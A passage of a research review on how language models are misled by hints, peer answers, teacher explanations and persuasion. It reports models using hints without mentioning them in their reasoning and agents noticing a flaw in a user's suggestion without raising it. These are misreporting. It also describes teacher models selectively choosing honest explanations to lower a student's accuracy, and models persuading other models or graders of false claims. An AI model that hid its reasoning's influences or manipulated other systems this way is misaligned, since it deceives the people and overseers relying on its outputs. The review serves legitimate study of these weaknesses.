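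The reported accuracies appear to count only replies in the required format, which can understate the harm a hint does. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Gemini 2 Flash gave 73 valid replies out of 100 without a hint but only 35 when the hint was just a wrong number. The number of valid right answers fell from 50 to 22, while accuracy among valid replies fell only from 68.5% to 62.9%. Some of the invalid replies may also have contained right answers.

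### The supposed author

A suggestion's effect on a model depends on who seems to have made it, but even an untrustworthy source has some influence. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) added a hint to multiple-choice questions: "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?" Other versions replaced the professor with the user's friend, the user's dog or "a malicious actor trying to mislead you". The researchers chose the hinted option without regard to whether it was right.

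One study tested three small open models with two to four billion parameters, asking each question hundreds of times with and without the hint to measure how much the hint changed the probability of an answer.

The odds of an answer are its probability divided by the combined probability of all other answers, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For Qwen 3.5 2B, the dog's suggestion added 2.40 to the log-odds of the hinted option on average. If the model chose that option 20% of the time without a hint, the option's odds would be 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Adding 2.40 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by e^2.40, or about 11, which gives odds of 2.76 and a probability of 2.76/3.76, or 73%.

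| Supposed author | Average shift in log-odds (Qwen) | Odds multiplied by | A probability of 20% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor | 3.86 | 47 | 92% |
| Dog | 2.40 | 11 | 73% |
| Malicious actor | 0.44 | 1.6 | 28% |

The friend had nearly the same effect as the dog. The results were similar for Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model, with shifts of 3.42 for the professor, 2.08 for the dog and 0.44 for the malicious actor.

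The malicious actor's suggestion had a small effect on average, but the effect varied widely between questions, and on some the model moved away from the suggestion. In some of its written reasoning, Gemma treated the suggestion as an instruction and concluded that it had to choose the malicious actor's letter. In other cases it rejected the suggestion because of the actor's stated intent.

On questions where the hinted option was wrong, Guo and colleagues found that the malicious hint lowered Qwen's accuracy by about three percentage points on typical questions and by 7 to 11 points on those where ordinary hints had influenced the model most. Much of a hint's effect therefore depends on the question. The dog hint and the friend hint also tended to influence a model on the same questions, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across the three models.

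For a given author, the average shift was about the same whether the hinted option started with a probability of 10% or 90%. The same shift can therefore lead to very different final probabilities, depending on how sure the model was. The dog's suggestion would raise a wrong option from 50% to 92%, but from 10% to only 55%. This supports what *Locating Sycophancy* points out, that a model may flip less often just because its original answer had a bigger lead. Even so, a rise from 10% to 55% would turn a rare mistake into the model's most common answer.

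Guo and colleagues then tested whether models use information about how reliable a source is. They told the model that a predictor is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If the hinted option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If another option is right, the predictor names the hinted one with probability (1 − r)/3. Bayes' rule says that the log-odds should change by the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities:

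shift = log(3r/(1 − r))

When the predictor's stated accuracy (r) is 25%, it is guessing, so the shift towards the predicted option should be zero, but it was 2.70 for Qwen and 1.59 for Gemma. At r = 0%, the predicted option must be wrong, yet Qwen still shifted towards it by 2.00 and Gemma by 1.72. Raising r from 5% to 95% should add 5.89 to the shift, but it added only 1.46 for Qwen and 0.40 for Gemma.

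The models distinguished suggestions for an option from suggestions against it. When the professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But the models gave far too little weight to how often the source was right.

Training may be one cause. Suppose a developer rewards a model by R (here a reward, not the repair rate) whenever it gives the hinted answer, and applies a penalty with weight β for moving away from its earlier behaviour. The best policy under this rule raises the log-odds of the hinted answer by R/β over the earlier model's log-odds on the same prompt, whether or not the hint's source is reliable.

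Guo and colleagues tried this on a tiny model that they had first trained to ignore an uninformative source. After they rewarded it equally for following that source and an informative one, it followed both, although it still gave more weight to the informative one. The experiment shows one way such behaviour can arise, but without the training records of Qwen, Gemma and the third model, SmolLM3, they could not confirm that it arose this way in those models. Larger models may also be better at distinguishing between sources.

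### Wrong peers and right peers

When peers agree on an answer, they may hurt a model more if they are wrong than they help it if they are right. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) compared these two effects in four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, using 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, read the answers of six invented peers, given without reasons, and then answered again.

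In the mixed condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. In the other conditions, all six gave the right answer or all six gave the same wrong one. The table shows averages across the four models.

| | Mixed peers | Unanimous peers | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers that became wrong (unanimous peers wrong) | 15.6% | 62.9% | 47.3 points |
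| Wrong answers that became right (unanimous peers right) | 32.7% | 51.5% | 18.8 points |

Qu and colleagues describe the first effect as five times larger, based on odds ratios of 28.5 and 5.2 from their statistical model. In percentage points, the increase is about 2.5 times as large.

The choice of baseline explains some of this. In the mixed condition, the right answer already had more votes than any other, which would have helped the model correct wrong answers and keep right ones. Moving to six right peers added three votes for the right answer, while moving to six wrong peers removed its three votes and put all six on the same wrong answer. The rates with unanimous peers are closer together, at 62.9% and 51.5%.

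The two rates also come from different questions. As Qu and colleagues note, the questions that a model first got wrong were probably harder, and an answer without reasons may not be enough to correct the model. Also, any wrong answer counts as harm, but only the right one counts as a correction.

The models behind this average also differed widely. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, with a rise of 9.6 points in harmful changes and 15.5 points in helpful ones. When all six peers said they were unsure, it still changed 44.3% of its answers, compared with an average of 25.3% across the four models. Many of its changes therefore had nothing to do with any peer's answer.

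The accuracy formula shows how much the asymmetry matters. Suppose that a receiver is right on 80% of questions, and that its six peers always agree with each other and are equally likely to be right whether or not the receiver was. Suppose also that right peers never spoil a right answer and wrong peers never correct a wrong one. At the average rates, reading the peers then raises the receiver's accuracy only if they are right more than 83% of the time. If the two rates were equal, the threshold would be 80%, so the asymmetry adds about three points and the rest comes from the receiver's own accuracy. In practice the peers would have to be better still, because they are likely to fail on many of the same questions as the receiver.

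Giving one peer a title such as "team leader" had a smaller effect than agreement among peers. With mixed peers, the title raised harmful changes from 15.6% to 20.6% and lowered helpful ones from 32.7% to 30.4%. When Qu and colleagues gave such titles to more peers, the models moved further towards those peers' answer, whether right or wrong.

### Whether capability protects a receiver

A more capable receiving model may be more confident in its correct answers, so that a misleading hint changes fewer of them, and it may be better at checking the hint. Neither advantage guarantees resistance, because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how easily they change their answers.

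Neither a model's accuracy without hints nor its size explains well how easily it is misled. In Shafiei and colleagues' English test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had nearly the same accuracy without hints (58.3% and 57.4%), but with misleading hints Claude fell to 24.5% and GPT-4o to 44.0%. The four models in Qu and colleagues' experiment were similar in size, but the share of right answers they abandoned when six peers were wrong ranged from 18.4% to 95.5%.

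Wu and colleagues suggest that greater capability alone may not solve the problem, because the models seemed more susceptible on benchmarks where they normally did well. This pattern is much weaker in the harm rates, which measure how often a wrong suggestion made the models fail tasks they had solved without it. The five models solved an average of 81% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which asks agents to fix real software bugs, and failed 18% of those when given a wrong suggestion. On Humanity's Last Exam, they answered 47% of the questions correctly and failed 23% of those when given one. When base accuracy is low, more wrong answers can become right by chance, which makes the relative drop in accuracy on a hard benchmark look smaller.

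Comparisons between models depend on which model writes the hints. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the newer model from Google's faster and cheaper line, each solved 60 tasks on Terminal-Bench. With misleading suggestions, Pro then failed 30 of those tasks and Flash failed 15. Flash may have been much more resistant, but because each model had written its own suggestions, Pro's may also have been more convincing.

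The gap was much smaller on SWE-bench Verified, where both models received suggestions from Gemini 3.5 Flash and the harm rates were 16.6% and 13.1%. It was large again on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software tasks, where the rates were 35.9% and 6.5%, although Gemini 3.7 Flash attempted only 200 of the 731 tasks.

The tests also differ in how much they let capable models use their abilities. Shafiei and colleagues allowed no reasoning, so being better at reasoning could not help a model. Wu and colleagues let their agents inspect files and run programs. A fair test of whether scale protects a receiver would give models of different sizes the same hints and the same chance to check them, and would compare the models on questions where their original answers had similar leads. Hou and colleagues, who did use one writer for all their receivers, found no significant relationship between base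 accuracy and harm rate.

### Resistance and receptivity

A receiver needs resistance, the ability to keep a right answer when a hint is wrong, and receptivity, the ability to accept a correction when a hint is right. Resistance is one minus the harm rate for wrong hints, and receptivity is the repair rate for right hints. A receiver that ignores every hint has perfect resistance, but hints can't improve its answers.

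Qu and colleagues' results for unanimous peers without titles show how closely the two can oppose each other:

| Receiver | Resistance: right answers kept against six wrong peers | Receptivity: wrong answers corrected by six right peers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 81.6% | 5.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 38.7% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.4% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.5% | 98.2% |

Ranking the models by resistance exactly reverses their ranking by receptivity. Qwen2.5-7B almost always went along with its peers, while Gemma-2-9B rarely did. The models seem to differ mainly in how readily they change an answer, and much less in how well they tell good advice from bad.

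Common remedies tend to adjust the same willingness to change answers. Qu and colleagues asked the models to think step by step and, in a separate test, to reflect on the conversation before giving a final answer. Thinking step by step reduced harmful changes only when all six peers were wrong. Reflection made the models less willing to change their answers overall, so they also kept more of their wrong answers. Neither method reliably reduced harmful changes while preserving helpful ones. In the debates described in the previous section, promising the models a payoff for right answers also failed to reduce harmful changes.

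Warnings can look more effective than they are because many tests contain only wrong hints. Wu and colleagues gave agents a general warning that users sometimes ask for a solution that does not address their real problem, and told them to evaluate suggestions critically.

| Receiver and benchmark | No suggestion | Wrong suggestion | Wrong suggestion and warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Terminal-Bench | 67.4% | 36.0% | 55.1% |
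| Gemini 3.5 Flash, Terminal-Bench | 68.5% | 44.9% | 57.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, Terminal-Bench | 67.4% | 53.9% | 68.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SWE-bench Verified | 77.2% | 68.8% | 68.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 78.0% | 70.8% | 72.8% |

The warning helped a great deal on Terminal-Bench but very little on SWE-bench Verified. Since every suggestion was wrong, an agent that ignored all users' suggestions would have done well. The experiment measures how well an agent resists bad suggestions but not whether it still accepts good ones, so a developer would need to repeat it with good suggestions before using the warning.

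Guo and colleagues tried a more direct warning. They presented a hint as an excerpt from an external web page, and told the model that the excerpt was untrusted and not to rely on the suggested answer. For Qwen, this reduced the shift caused by the professor's hint from 3.67 to 1.71, and the shift caused by the dog's hint from 2.01 to 0.99. A shift of 1.71 would still raise an option's probability from 20% to 58%.

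To improve both rates, a receiver needs evidence that separates right hints from wrong ones. Software tests can provide this because they check the result regardless of where the idea came from. On SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues instructed agents to follow the wrong suggestions exactly. Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 50.2% of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash 60.6%, which they attribute to the agents running tests and correcting their own work. Some of the suggestions may also have been harmless, since the writer had to produce one even when it could find no damaging idea.

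Reasoning can serve the same purpose as a test if the model derives an answer independently of the hint, but it is less useful if the model only reasons about whether to agree with the hint. The results on GSM-Hard also show that a model can do a lot of arithmetic and still be calculating the value of the wrong hint.

### Use of hints without mention

A model's written reasoning does not reliably show whether a hint changed its answer. In *Unspoken Hints*, giving Gemini 2 Flash the correct answer raised its accuracy on AIME problems from 68.5% to 94.4%, but none of its valid replies mentioned the hint. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 17.5% to 47.9%, and 4.2% of its replies mentioned the hint. When the hint looked like restricted data accidentally left in the prompt, GPT-4o's accuracy reached 70.8%, but only 3.1% of its replies mentioned it. Models can also present a hint as their own idea. In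 one of Wu and colleagues' software tasks, the user wrongly blamed a web form for not cleaning its input, and Gemini 3.5 Flash later wrote that it had "initially" thought this itself. In simulated customer-service conversations, by contrast, the agents' private reasoning usually identified the flaw in the user's suggestion, but in 23% to 34% of those cases the three Gemini models never raised it with the user. A judge model that classifies agents' reasoning by their stated reasons for complying will therefore miss some of the influence that comparing runs with and without the hint would reveal.

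## Why a stronger teacher can also mislead

A model can be good at a task and still write hints that lower another model's accuracy on it. Most research on this problem calls the model that writes the hints the teacher and the model that receives them the student. The student may be unable to carry out the steps in a hint. A teacher that has the answer may give it away, or leave out a step the student needs. A capable teacher can also mislead on purpose, and may do it better than a weak one.

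### Harm from a stronger teacher's honest explanations

In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) had a student model answer questions using a teacher's explanation instead of its own. Their main pair was two Google models, Flan-T5-XL as the teacher and the smaller Flan-T5-Large (780 million parameters) as the student. The student answered yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA that require several facts, such as whether a snowy owl could survive in the Sonoran Desert. It scored 58.5% with its own explanations and 63.0% with the teacher's.

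This 4.5-point gain is the net result of many changes in both directions. Saha and colleagues also measured how much each explanation raised the student's confidence in the right answer, ranked the questions by that increase, and gave the student explanations for the highest-ranked questions first. Accuracy peaked at 81.5% when the student had explanations for 60% of the questions, then fell to 63.0% when it had them for all. The explanations must therefore have repaired at least 23.0% of all answers and spoiled at least 18.5%. Dividing the first figure by the share of answers that started out wrong, and the second by the share that started out right, gives the minimum repair and harm rates.

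| Teacher, student and questions | Student alone | All explanations | Peak | Repair rate, at least | Harm rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XL teaches Large, StrategyQA | 58.5% | 63.0% | 81.5% | 55% | 32% |
| Large teaches XL, StrategyQA | 68.1% | 61.9% | 80.9% | 40% | 28% |
| XL teaches Large, CommonsenseQA | 84.8% | 89.7% | 95.6% | 71% | 6.9% |

On StrategyQA, the stronger teacher therefore made about a third or more of its student's right answers wrong. It still raised accuracy because this student had many wrong answers to correct. The weaker teacher made at least a similar share of its student's right answers wrong, but that student started with more right answers to lose.

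These models always chose their most probable next word, so random sampling did not cause the flips. But a student that scores 58.5% on yes-or-no questions is close to guessing on many of them, and almost any new explanation could change its answer. The harm rate was much lower on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test where the student already scored 85%.

A teacher's accuracy also doesn't fully carry over to its student. On StrategyQA, Meta's LLaMA-7B scored 61.1% alone and 69.4% with explanations from LLaMA-65B, while LLaMA-65B scored 77.6% with its own explanations.

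### Fine-tuning on reasoning that does not fit the student

The best-known evidence that strong models can be poor teachers is about fine-tuning, not hints in a prompt. In fine-tuning, a developer trains the student model further on the teacher's text, which changes the student's weights. A hint does not change the weights, and the student only has to use it once.

*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared twenty models as sources of answers for fine-tuning five base models. Larger and stronger models were not necessarily better teachers of smaller ones, which the paper calls the Larger Models' Paradox. Existing measures could not reliably predict which teacher would work best because they ignored how compatible the teacher was with the student. A new measure that accounts for compatibility outperformed almost all of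 them.

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, describe a "small model learnability gap" in students with three billion parameters or fewer. They fine-tuned ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems and averaged each student's scores on five mathematics tests. One comparison used two Qwen teachers with 32 billion parameters, one that writes long solutions with much checking and backtracking and one that writes short solutions. The other used teachers with 72 billion and three billion parameters.

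| Student | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

All five students with three billion parameters or fewer (these three and two Llama models) did better with short solutions. The evidence on teacher size is weaker. Only the three smallest students did better with the small teacher, while both three-billion-parameter students did slightly better with the large one. Some of these differences are also very small. AIME, one of the five tests, has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the average by about 0.7 points, more than the 0.3-point difference for Qwen2.5-3B.

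Li and colleagues suggest that small student models lack the subject knowledge to follow elaborate reasoning. The difference in score between training on long solutions and training on short ones was much smaller for a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics than for the general model of the same size. Training Qwen2.5-3B on a mix of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training on either kind alone.

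*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeats these experiments with the public code and data, and also reports each student's score before fine-tuning. In most cases, fine-tuning lowered the student's score, so the original comparisons mostly show which teacher did less damage. Kajitsuka and colleagues think training on the teacher's solutions may have overwritten abilities the students already had.

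They also object that Li and colleagues kept only the training problems that both teachers solved. This makes it easier to isolate the effect of the teachers' reasoning, but it removes a strong teacher's practical advantages of solving more problems and harder ones.

In their own test, Kajitsuka and colleagues let each teacher contribute every example it answered correctly. They compared teachers with 14 and 72 billion parameters on 15 reasoning tasks where the teachers far outperformed the students. Fine-tuning consistently helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students tended to learn more from the smaller teacher, so a poor fit between teacher and student was common. But on tasks where one teacher was much more accurate than the other, such as sorting words or completing bracket sequences, the more accurate teacher's students did as well as the other's or better.

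The clearest support for that conclusion comes from only two tasks. On a task about logical fallacies, one teacher also did much better than the other, but its students had no consistent advantage. Fine-tuning did not reliably help either teacher's students on that task.

### Explanations that resemble the student's own

Zhao, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are In-context Teachers for Knowledge Reasoning*, found a similar problem without fine-tuning. They gave the student five worked examples in its prompt, followed by a new medical exam question. The teacher received the answer to each example question and wrote the explanation. The table gives the students' accuracy on the new questions.

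| Source of the explanations | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Mistral-7B | Phi3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 28.4% | 31.1% | 31.8% | 49.5% |
| Human experts | 27.3% | 31.4% | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| The student itself | 30.6% | 35.5% | 44.2% | 57.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 18.1% | 34.4% | 43.1% | 57.7% |

GPT-3.5's explanations badly hurt only the weakest student, Llama2-7B, lowering its accuracy by ten points compared with examples that had no explanations. The resulting 18.1% is lower than random guessing would score on questions with four or five options, so Llama2-7B may often have failed to give a usable answer. For the other three students, accuracy with GPT-3.5's explanations was within about one point of accuracy with the student's own.

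Zhao and colleagues measured how closely each teacher's explanations resembled the student's own, using a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The students' accuracy rose with this resemblance, most clearly for the students stronger than Llama2-7B. The correlation alone is weak evidence that resemblance helps, because each student had only a few teachers, and a teacher whose explanations resemble the student's may be better for other reasons.

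Zhao and colleagues tested this more directly by changing the teacher. They fine-tuned small teachers on 500 of the student's own explanations and then had them write new examples, a method they call Teach-Back. Phi3-mini's accuracy was 54.4% with examples from the original Mistral-7B and 59.3% with examples from the fine-tuned version, compared with 57.7% with GPT-3.5's examples. The fine-tuned Mistral-7B was also a better teacher of GPT-3.5 than the human experts, by about five points. Llama2-7B was a less effective teacher even after the same training, so imitating the student does not make every model a good teacher.

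Whether the explanations were correct made surprisingly little difference. GPT-3.5 scored 59.4% on one set of medical questions when its examples were its own explanations of randomly chosen wrong answers, and 59.6% when they were its explanations of right answers. These examples concern other questions, so the student can copy their style of reasoning without adopting their false conclusions. A false hint about the question itself is much more harmful, as the experiments with planted hints showed.

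*Representational Alignment Supports Effective Teaching* (Sucholutsky, Collins and colleagues, 2024) separated a teacher's accuracy from its fit with the student in a simulation without language models. The teacher and student each have a grid of the same items, possibly in different positions. The teacher knows every item's category and reveals one example from each category. The student then gives every other item the category of the nearest example on its own grid.

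If the teacher's and student's grids differ, an item that is central to its category on the teacher's grid may lie among items from another category on the student's. The teacher labels the item correctly, but the student then applies that label to neighbours from the other category. In the simulation, some teachers that made more labelling errors but had a grid similar to the student's taught better than more accurate teachers with a different grid.

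A follow-up with 480 people gave broadly similar results. People were about as accurate with an error-free teacher whose alignment score was 0.3 as with a teacher who had a 40% error rate and a score of 0.8. The relationship was less clear when the categories formed columns, because people often used strategies other than choosing the nearest example. Sucholutsky and colleagues added the teachers' errors only when analysing the data. The simulated students could not adapt their grids, ask questions or judge whether a teacher was reliable, all of which could reduce the harm from a poor fit.

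### Hints taken from the start of a solution

Weaker models can benefit greatly when a strong model's hint is the opening of its own solution. *Pay for Hints, Not Answers* (Dong, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) calls this method LLM Shepherding. The large model starts to answer the question and stops after a set number of tokens (words or pieces of words). The small model receives the question and this opening, then writes its own complete response. The method is meant to save money, since the user pays for only part of an answer from the large model.

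Three Llama student models attempted 776 problems from GSM8K, a grade-school math dataset. The hints came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that scores 98.0% by itself. Hint length is expressed as a percentage of that model's full response.

| Hint length | 1B student | 3B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 42.8% | 77.5% | 84.8% |
| 10% | 44.2% | 81.1% | 87.8% |
| 30% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 89.2% |
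| 50% | 57.7% | 85.4% | 91.2% |
| 70% | 66.8% | 89.8% | 94.2% |
| 90% | 76.0% | 94.1% | 95.2% |

The harm rate for the 8B student must have been low. With the longest hint, the student got only 4.8% of all problems wrong, so even if it had solved every one of those without a hint, the harm rate would be 5.7%. The repair rate must have been at least 68%.

Unlike advice about how to solve a problem, these hints contain part of a solution that is nearly always correct. The student can continue the calculation without having to turn general guidance into steps. The first 90% of a short arithmetic solution has probably done most of the arithmetic and may already contain the final number. The gains from the longest hints are therefore weak evidence of whether a large model can teach a small one to reason. The gains from 10% hints are better evidence, but they are much smaller, at 3.6 points for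 the 3B student and 3.0 for the 8B student.

Some of the fit problem remains. Even with the longest hint, the 1B student failed on 24% of the problems. It recovered about 60% of the gap between its own score and the large model's, while the larger students recovered about 80%. But the two models did not need to come from the same family. A 3B Llama student's accuracy also rose with hint length when a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model from Google wrote the openings.

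The benefit of hints also depends on the task. On two sets of programming problems, hints shorter than about 40% of the full response gave no reliable gain. The opening of a program may contain only definitions and setup, leaving the student to work out the difficult part.

### Teachers that know the answer

Developers often give the teacher the right answer before it writes a hint, to make the hint more reliable. But the teacher may then leak the answer in the hint, or write an explanation that makes sense only to someone who already knows the answer.

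Zhao and colleagues' definitions make the second fault easy to see. For a given question, the ideal explanation and the one that a teacher writes are the results of two different searches:

ideal explanation = the text that makes the student most likely to give the right answer

written explanation = the text that the teacher finds most likely, given the question and the answer

The second search does not involve the student. If a step is obvious once the teacher has the answer, a likely explanation may omit it, even though the student cannot reach the answer without it.

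The first search has the opposite weakness. If nothing restricts the text, the best "explanation" is usually just the answer, and the student learns nothing about how to find it. A leaked answer can make a hint look excellent in testing, where the developer gives the teacher the right answers. In normal use, the teacher must rely on its own answer, so the gain may disappear. Developers can check hints for leakage before using them.

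A complete explanation of a GSM8K problem works out the answer, so Saha and colleagues passed on only the first step of the teacher's explanation. First steps written by people raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy from 9.6% to 21.1%, but first steps written by LLaMA-13B raised it only to 12.3%.

They also tried having the teacher give its answer before its reasons, in the form "The answer is X because Y". The student scored between 1.0 and 2.6 points lower than when the teacher reasoned first, whatever share of the questions had explanations. This is consistent with the idea that a teacher's explanations are less useful once it has settled on an answer. However, the differences are about as large as the variation between runs, and the teacher gave its own answers, which were sometimes wrong.

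Two of their examples show how hard it is to include the missing step without giving away the answer. One question was whether a computer can be programmed entirely in Boolean algebra. LLaMA-65B explained that Boolean algebra deals with true and false values and that a program is a set of instructions. LLaMA-7B answered "no" because the explanation didn't connect the two facts. Given a second explanation, that programmers use Boolean algebra, LLaMA-7B correctly answered "yes". Another question was whether Planned Parenthood, a health-care organisation, can tell a university that a student has herpes. The successful explanation was that the organisation has no access to the person's medical records, which comes close to giving the answer.

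The successful explanations came from a teacher that was first given human-written explanations that had corrected this student's mistakes. They tended to be shorter and simpler. In one case, the first explanation correctly stated that US presidents McKinley and Lincoln were both assassinated, but included so many other facts that the student answered that they had not met a similar fate. Tailoring explanations raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy by up to 2.4 points, but the gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

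### Choosing which questions to explain

A teacher that can predict how a student will react can use that ability to help or to harm. Saha and colleagues gave the teacher a few examples of the student's answers, some with the student's own explanations and some with the teacher's. From these, the teacher predicted how confident the student would be in the right answer to a new question in each case. The expected utility of an explanation is the difference between the two predictions:

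expected utility = predicted confidence with the teacher's explanation − predicted confidence without it

Suppose the teacher predicts that an explanation will raise the student's confidence in the right answer from 40% to 70%. The explanation's expected utility is then 0.30. On another question, the teacher might predict a drop from 80% to 55%, an expected utility of −0.25. A helpful teacher would explain only the first question, while a teacher that reverses the ranking would explain only the second.

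Saha and colleagues tested both rankings with Flan-T5-XL as the teacher and Flan-T5-Large as the student. In a separate experiment, they kept the helpful ranking but gave the teacher false explanations to imitate. They made these by changing a few words in true explanations, for example to say that strawberries grow high up on a tree. The table gives the student's accuracy on StrategyQA.

| Share of questions explained | Random choice | Most useful first | Least useful first | False examples, most useful first |
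|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% | 58.5% |
| 20% | 60.4% | 67.8% | 53.0% | 67.0% |
| 40% | 61.1% | 71.3% | 51.1% | 69.9% |
| 60% | 61.0% | 71.2% | 50.8% | 68.7% |
| 80% | 64.3% | 69.9% | 53.4% | 66.7% |
| 100% | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.5% | 62.7% |

When the ranking was reversed and 60% of the questions were explained, accuracy fell to 50.8%, about what random guessing would score on yes-or-no questions. When the student imitated false explanations, its accuracy was only about two points lower than with honest ones, and still higher than with no help.

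The reversed ranking withheld the most useful explanations, which denied the student gains of up to 12.8 points but could not lower its accuracy below 58.5%, because the student then answered on its own. Accuracy fell 7.7 points below that level because the student also received honest explanations on questions where the teacher predicted they would mislead it. The teacher had not been told to write anything false, and the same explanations raised the student's accuracy when it received all of them.

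To detect this manipulation, a developer would have to compare the questions that received hints with those that did not, and measure how well the student does on both. Reading hints one at a time would not reveal it, because a helpful teacher could have given the same explanations.

The explanations could push the student's accuracy below random guessing. They could turn at least 18.5% of all answers from right to wrong, so a teacher that predicted the student's reactions perfectly could have lowered accuracy to about 40%.

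The small effect of false examples does not show that falsehoods are less dangerous than selective honesty. The teacher was a small model imitating a few edited examples, so many of its explanations may still have been true or useful. It also gave them on the questions where it predicted they would help most. Saha and colleagues did not combine false explanations with the reversed ranking. Planted hints from more capable writers did far more damage, though in both cases the intent to mislead came from the researchers.

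Knowing the right answers helps a teacher choose which questions to explain. When Flan-T5-XL used its own answers instead, explaining the 20% of questions it ranked highest gave a student accuracy of 62.3%, down from 67.8% with the right answers and close to the 60.4% from random choice. With LLaMA-65B, a much stronger teacher, the same change barely lowered the accuracy of its student, LLaMA-7B, from 66.5% to 66.2%. A stronger teacher can therefore choose better which questions to explain when it lacks the right answers, and this ability would be equally useful for misleading the student.

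A weaker teacher can help a stronger student if it chooses the right questions to explain. Flan-T5-Large's explanations lowered Flan-T5-XL's accuracy from 68.1% to 64.0% when they covered a random 60% of the questions, but raised it to 72.6% when they covered the 60% with the highest expected utility. This ranking used the correct answers, which a teacher would not normally have.

*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger models, such as DeepSeek-R1, gain substantially more from revealing information selectively. The paper builds on Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 theory of Bayesian persuasion, in which an adviser influences a decision by choosing what true information to reveal, and the receiver knows how the adviser chooses.

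Suppose one answer option is right on 30% of questions, and a receiver accepts it only if it is at least 50% likely to be right. Without advice, the receiver always rejects it. An adviser then shows a true fact supporting the option whenever it is right, and on three in seven of the questions where it is wrong. The receiver sees the fact on 60% of questions, and the option is right on half of those. The receiver therefore goes from never accepting the option to accepting it on 60% of questions, although the adviser never lied.

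However, the receiver's accuracy does not fall. It is still wrong on 30% of questions. A receiver that knows how the adviser selects its facts can ignore them, so on average they cannot lower its accuracy. Selective honesty lowers accuracy only if the receiver misjudges how the adviser chose what to reveal. Language models are prone to this mistake, since the small models that Guo and colleagues tested gave far too little weight to a source's reliability.

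### Whether stronger models are more persuasive

Larger models tend to be better at persuading people, but the evidence that they are better at persuading other models is mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) covers 91,000 conversations between people and models. Larger models were more persuasive when their later training was the same, and models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with checkable claims. Claims by GPT-4.5, one of the largest models in the study, were less accurate on average than those by the much older GPT-3.5. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) also cites studies that link size to persuasiveness, and notes that the effect may level off.

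*Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025) tested persuasion between Qwen models with 1.8 to 14 billion parameters. Larger persuaders were only marginally more persuasive, and sometimes slightly less. The listener's size mattered much more. One suggested explanation is that a sophisticated argument does not persuade a listener that cannot follow it. If so, persuasion, like teaching, depends on the fit between the two models.

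Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had four models try to convince one another of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. The most successful persuaders were two small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Falcon-3-7B, although even the best had trouble succeeding more than half the time. GPT-4o, the strongest model overall, was the hardest to persuade but not the best persuader. Llama-3.1-8B rarely succeeded, which Ju and colleagues attribute to its cautious safety training. The ranking may therefore reflect each model's willingness to argue for a falsehood as well as its skill at persuasion.

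The best tactic depended on the fact. In one test, GPT-4o convinced another copy of GPT-4o that Roth had worked in Paris by posing as a scholar of European cultural history and citing a supposed journal study, but not by giving a long list of the city's attractions. For a false claim about a society of British artists, a long list worked better than an appeal to authority.

Larger models do not reliably resist persuasive wording either. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to score faulty mathematical solutions from 0 to 5, with and without persuasive remarks. One remark claimed that the solution followed reasoning the model had consistently supported. On one set of problems, this remark raised the average score given by Qwen2.5-14B from 3.64 to 3.76, and the average given by the larger Qwen2.5-72B from 3.51 to 3.69. The increases were small, but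 the remark contained no mathematics that could justify them.

A model can also become more persuasive without becoming more capable in general. Ju and colleagues trained the three open models on pairs of their own messages, one that had convinced a listener and one that had failed, using 3,000 facts. The models became more persuasive with most tactics, while their general abilities stayed about the same. A model's scores on ordinary tasks may therefore be a poor guide to how well it can mislead another model.

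## Context files and skill files that agents reuse

The same context file or skill file goes into many prompts, so its mistakes can recur until someone edits it. The writer also has to write it without seeing the tasks, and may be giving advice on bugs that nobody has reported yet.

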